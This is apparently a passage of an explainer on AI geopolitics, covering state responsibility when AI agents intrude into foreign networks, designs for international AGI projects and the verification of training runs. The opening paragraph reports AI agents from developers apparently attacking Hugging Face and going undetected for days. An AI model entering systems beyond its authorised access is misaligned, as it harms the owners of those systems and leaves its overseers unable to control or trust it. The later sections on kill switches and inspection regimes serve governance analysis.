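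The delays may be more worrying than the damage. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July covered tests going back to April. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials might have spent a week sincerely denying their country's involvement and then had to admit they were wrong. A military laboratory might have been just as slow to notice, so the remedy is better monitoring and a duty to report quickly, whoever owns the project.

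### When a state is answerable for a company

International law usually treats a private company's actions as the company's own rather than a state's. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts and governments widely follow. The table applies these exceptions to an AI agent that enters a foreign computer system.

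| Who was running the agent | Is the home state answerable? |
|---|---|
| A military laboratory or civilian agency | Yes, even if staff exceeded their orders |
| A company using governmental powers that the law gave it | Yes, for its use of those powers |
| A company acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Yes |
| A company acting on its own | No, unless the state adopts the act as its own |
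| A company acting on its own, when the state knew and could have stopped it | Possibly, for failing to act |

The International Court of Justice requires a high degree of control before it holds a state responsible for the acts of a private group. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the Contra rebels. It did not hold the country responsible for the rebels' crimes, because there was not enough proof that American officials had controlled the operations in which they were committed. By this standard, a Pentagon contract with OpenAI would not make the United States responsible for everything that OpenAI's agents do. But if American officers used a company's model to attack a foreign network, the attack would be an act of the United States.

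A state can also become responsible for private acts by endorsing them afterwards. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and the court later held Iran responsible for the occupation partly because its leaders had publicly endorsed it. The last row of the table is based on the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks.

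A state is responsible only if the act also breaks an international obligation, and governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer without causing damage breaks one. Even if it does, an intrusion like the one in Australia would be far too minor to justify armed self-defence. If the intruder were a Pentagon agent, the victim would have a stronger legal claim against the United States and might be entitled to retaliate in limited ways. If it were a company's agent acting on its own, the victim would normally have to ask Washington to investigate and stop the company.

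This legal distance can keep an accident from becoming a dispute between governments, but it can also tempt governments to use companies as cover. Proof that officials gave an order would usually be in company records and classified government files, which the victim cannot inspect. After a real accident, a suspicious rival might therefore assume that the company was following secret orders.

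## Would an international project lower the risk?

An international project would do most to prevent a war over AI if the United States and China both took part, because each could then expect to share in the results. Governments show little interest in such a project. The most detailed plan starts with the United States and its allies, and Chinese leaders might see an allied project as a stronger opponent than any American company.

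### Why shared ownership might prevent an attack

A country that owns part of an AI project and has staff inside it knows roughly how far the work has gone, can expect some of the profits, and would destroy its own property by attacking. But a stake does little to prevent an attack if the rival expects the United States to break its promise. In the invented example of preventive attack, even a rival that was certain of American dominance stayed at peace if it expected to keep a tenth of the future prize. A 20 per cent stake would therefore be enough if the rival saw at least an even chance that the United States would honour it (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). If the rival saw only a 30 per cent chance, the same stake would be worth 0.06 and the rival would attack.

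Rivals have shared important projects before. The United States and Russia have run the International Space Station together since 1998, and each depends on the other's equipment. The partnership did not prevent Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 or its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though it survived both. A joint AI project might remove one reason for war between the United States and China but likewise leave their dispute over Taiwan unchanged.

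### Allies only, or rivals too?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that an AI race could cause a war because one side fears falling behind, or because both sides wrongly expect to win, since AI is harder to count than missiles. Chinese researchers inside a joint project could reduce both dangers by telling Beijing what the system could and could not do. An allied project would give Beijing no such information, and it would combine the money, chips and researchers of several rich countries. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, but an allied project could change that.

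Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a coalition of democracies led by the United States over a project run by the United Nations, because the coalition seems more feasible and would make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments. However, it lists China's likely absence from the coalition, which "could lead to racing or conflict", as a disadvantage compared with the UN project.

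*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more hopeful. It proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and suggests that an adversary would find it harder to portray a joint project as one country's illegitimate act. That might win over neutral governments, but a rival that fears defeat will probably care more about what the project can do than whether it is legitimate. Allies might also restrain Washington, since they could withhold money and talent or start their own project. This threat is limited because Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence.

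A nuclear plan from the 1960s shows that an international project among allies can still be military and can alarm a rival. The United States proposed a Multilateral Force of 25 ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. American officials hoped that sharing the weapons would keep West Germany from wanting its own. The Soviet Union objected strongly because it thought the plan would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons, although the United States would have kept a veto over their use. The United States dropped the plan in the mid-1960s, which removed an obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

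### Four designs

A CERN-style laboratory would be modelled on the European particle physics centre near Geneva. Forethought prefers an "Intelsat for AGI", named after a satellite consortium founded in 1964. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single organisation with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping private companies but letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them.

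| | CERN-style laboratory | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Allied states, or any willing state | Nine founders led by the United States; others may join | Any state that signs the treaty | Shareholders anywhere |
| Votes | One per state, as at CERN | In proportion to investment, with 52% for the United States | Left open | By number and class of shares |
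| Funding | Governments, by national income | Member governments and other investors | Member states | Private investors and state funds |
| Location | One shared site | Half the computing in the United States, half in other founding states | One secure site in a neutral country | A company in one host country, with data centres in several |
| Access to the models | CERN publishes its results; an AI laboratory would probably need limits | Founders hold parts of the encrypted weights; others buy restricted access | A small, vetted staff | Customers, within the host country's law |
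| Military use | Excluded at CERN | No general ban, but a promise not to violate countries' sovereignty | Left open | No special ban |

Forethought's proposed Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence with each other, and the other four make essential parts of the chip supply chain. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to do the research, and would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies could otherwise manage. The resulting lead would let the project slow down for safety, but it would also alarm China, which would be excluded.

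The voting rules would give China little power even if it joined. The eight other founders would hold 15 per cent of the shares between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that obeyed the limits on training, and new members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders together would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds, so if they all agreed, China could not block a decision even if it bought every share on offer and every other non-founder sided with it.

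Forethought thinks other countries might persuade the United States to share control by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or even attack data centres. It admits these threats are implausible today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe superintelligence is near. On this view, a dangerous confrontation could end peacefully in an international project, though the project could also come too late to prevent the confrontation.

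MAGIC goes furthest towards ending the race, because its members would ban all training runs above a certain size outside its own facility. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, argues that this limit would let researchers study how to control advanced systems without competing to build them first. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest somewhere like Singapore as a neutral site, because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. They do not discuss whether governments would accept the ban, although their case for peace depends on it and it is the hardest agreement to reach.

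Open Global Investment is closest to the present arrangement. Bostrom wants rival governments and their citizens to buy shares in the AI company, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise it. He argues that investment would give rivals an alternative to hostility or "desperate acts of sabotage", but he does not expect it to make them abandon their own projects.

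Shares need not bring much influence. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share has one vote and a founder's share might have 1,000. If 1 per cent of a company's shares were founders' shares and the rest were ordinary, a country that owned 20 per cent of the company in ordinary shares would have less than 2 per cent of the votes. It would profit from the company's success but could not stop the company from helping the American armed forces.

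### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. A group of advisers chaired by David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, had concluded that inspectors could not reliably stop a country from misusing its own nuclear plants. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors could then treat any national enrichment plant as a violation without proving what it was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so a government that seized those on its territory would not gain a monopoly.

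Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added that punishment for violators must be certain and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order on 19 June 1946. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their bombs within three months, and negotiate controls afterwards.

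Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its research and admitted inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union had a secret programme, and the Soviet Union did have one. Soviet leaders also expected the United States and its friends to control the new authority. In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

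Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb and may never have intended to stop. But China would be in the position that the Soviet Union refused if it had to stop training large models before the United States gave up control of its own. Forethought's plan would also face the Soviet objection to an authority with a permanent Western majority, because it gives the founders a two-thirds majority.

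### What CERN's ban on military work made possible

Twelve European countries signed CERN's convention in 1953. Under the convention, the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. These rules helped unlikely partners work together. West Germany could join while the Western Allies still restricted its nuclear research. Neutral Switzerland could host the laboratory, and communist Yugoslavia was a founding member. Because CERN published its results, members had little reason to worry about spies.

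The Soviet Union did not join CERN. It set up a separate institute with its allies at Dubna in 1956, but scientists from the two organisations exchanged visits, and from the late 1960s CERN physicists did experiments at a large Soviet accelerator. This contact probably did little to make war less likely, since neither side thought particle physics would decide the outcome of a war. CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia ended in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

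CERN could exclude military work because its research had almost no direct military use, which is not true of general-purpose AI. A laboratory that studied only safety would be less threatening, but the line between safety research and work that makes AI more powerful is uncertain. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a method for making small, controllable models more capable could also make the largest models much more powerful, so MAGIC would have to vet its safety research before sharing it. Bostrom adds that theft was never a serious concern in fundamental physics, whereas an AI laboratory would need to guard against spies among its international staff, some of whom might have diplomatic protection.

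### How Intelsat worked without the Soviet Union

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes a more commercial project. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a global network of communications satellites. An American company, Comsat, managed the project and hired other companies to develop the technology. Members paid for the network, earned a return on their investment and had free access to the project's inventions.

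Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States therefore began with 60.1 per cent, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

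The Soviet Union had little reason to join. Most of its long-distance communications were domestic, so it had less need for an international network and would have had few votes. The Americans had also kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because they feared Soviet delays. In 1971 the Soviet Union launched its own network, Intersputnik, which remained small.

Intelsat shows that allies can quickly build an important technology together under strong American leadership. The founders signed their agreement two years after Congress passed the necessary law, and the network covered the world by 1969. Intelsat is much weaker evidence about whether a joint project would lower the risk of war. The Soviet Union could tolerate exclusion from a telephone and television network because the network did not threaten its survival. Armed forces also built separate satellite systems for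 secret communications. Forethought acknowledges that AI's greater military importance would make sharing harder, and says including China could reduce the risk of war.

### What inspectors could see

Any ban on outside projects would depend on inspectors finding large training runs. They could check data centres, count chips and measure electricity use. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a register of advanced chips and note that cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. A government with its own secret data centre would not report it, so inspectors would also need records from chip factories and the right to visit suspicious sites.

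How hard it is to hide a training run depends on where the treaty sets the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2023. Forethought's draft treaty of 2026 uses 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times more. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 1,000 chips could reach the lower limit in about a month, while 100,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach the higher one. Inspectors would probably notice the larger data centre but could easily miss the smaller one.

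Better methods would gradually make the higher limit less useful. Suppose that each year researchers needed only a third as much computing to get the same performance. After four years, a model that first needed 100,000 chips would need about 1,200. Both proposals allow the limit to change, but lowering it would put more ordinary companies and universities under inspection.

Inspectors could not see what researchers had learned or find every copy of a model's weights, and they would struggle to tell what a model was for. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be distinct from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they say verification has worked before under those conditions. Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are hard to separate. Their view fits present practice better, since companies train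 their best models and serve their customers in the same kinds of data centre.

A monopoly such as MAGIC would make inspection simpler for the reason Lilienthal's group gave in 1946. If all large training runs outside the project were illegal, inspectors would only have to show that a run had taken place, not that it had a military purpose.

### Seizure, withdrawal and other objections

The host government might seize the project once it became valuable enough. Forethought worries mainly about the United States, which would host half of the computing. Its plan would therefore give every founding government access to a switch that could shut down the data centres, and the weights could be decrypted only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. Bostrom suggests that data centres should run only while they keep receiving coded messages from enough countries. If at least six of nine countries had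 to send messages, any four could stop the work by staying silent, but no country could stop it alone.

These devices would make a seizure harder, but a government with soldiers in the building might have time to bypass them. The United States might also refuse to rely in wartime on a system that its partners could switch off. Nobody has tested such an arrangement on a project this important.

Bostrom hopes that wealthy and influential shareholders would oppose a seizure. Foreign shareholders can also turn a seizure into a war, as happened with the Suez Canal. When Egypt nationalised the canal company in July 1956, the British government owned 44 per cent of it and most of the other shareholders were French. Britain and France invaded with Israel a few months later. They had other motives, including oil supplies and hostility to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, but the seizure gave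 them an occasion to act.

A host country can also keep a shareholder from using what it paid for. In the 1970s Iran lent $1 billion to Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, and acquired an indirect 10 per cent stake. After the 1979 revolution, the two governments argued over the money and the fuel, and France never delivered the enriched uranium. Iranian officials have since cited the dispute as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Chinese leaders who expected similar treatment from an American AI company would have good reason to continue their own research.

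A member could also leave and take the technology with it. MAGIC would limit this danger by vetting its scientists, telling each of them only what they needed to know and forbidding them to do similar work elsewhere. These precautions might not be enough. Abdul Qadeer Khan began Pakistan's enrichment work with designs he had taken in the 1970s from a Dutch contractor for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest letting many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. If China were left out of that research, however, it would lose much of the information that made a joint project reassuring.

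Joint projects can be slow. ITER, a fusion reactor in France whose partners include the United States, China and Russia, was once due to start operating in 2016 and is now due to start research in 2034. Forethought admits that bureaucracy could make an international project fall behind its competitors or manage its AI badly. Delay would matter much more if China or a private company were still racing than if the project had a monopoly and could take as long as safety required. Bostrom therefore prefers to start with an ordinary company, which needs no treaty, and add international agreements later.

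A single project could also become too powerful, as critics of a merged Western project fear. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could be powerful compared with any single member. Forethought replies that a coalition is less likely than one country to become a dictatorship, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. This is plausible while the members have similar power. With 52 per cent of the votes and half the data centres, the United States would be much stronger than its partners, so the checks on major decisions would depend heavily on the switches and encryption.

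### What governments have proposed

None of the main government initiatives of 2025 and 2026 would put the leading models under joint ownership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites a report that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for a research effort inspired by CERN. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres, and compared it to a CERN for AI. The plan is meant to help European companies and scientists compete, and does not bring the United States and China together.

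In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. It would coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI, but Chinese companies would keep their own models. The following month the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can inspect or build anything.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on a year later fits that position, because the two governments can exchange warnings without giving each other any say over their models.
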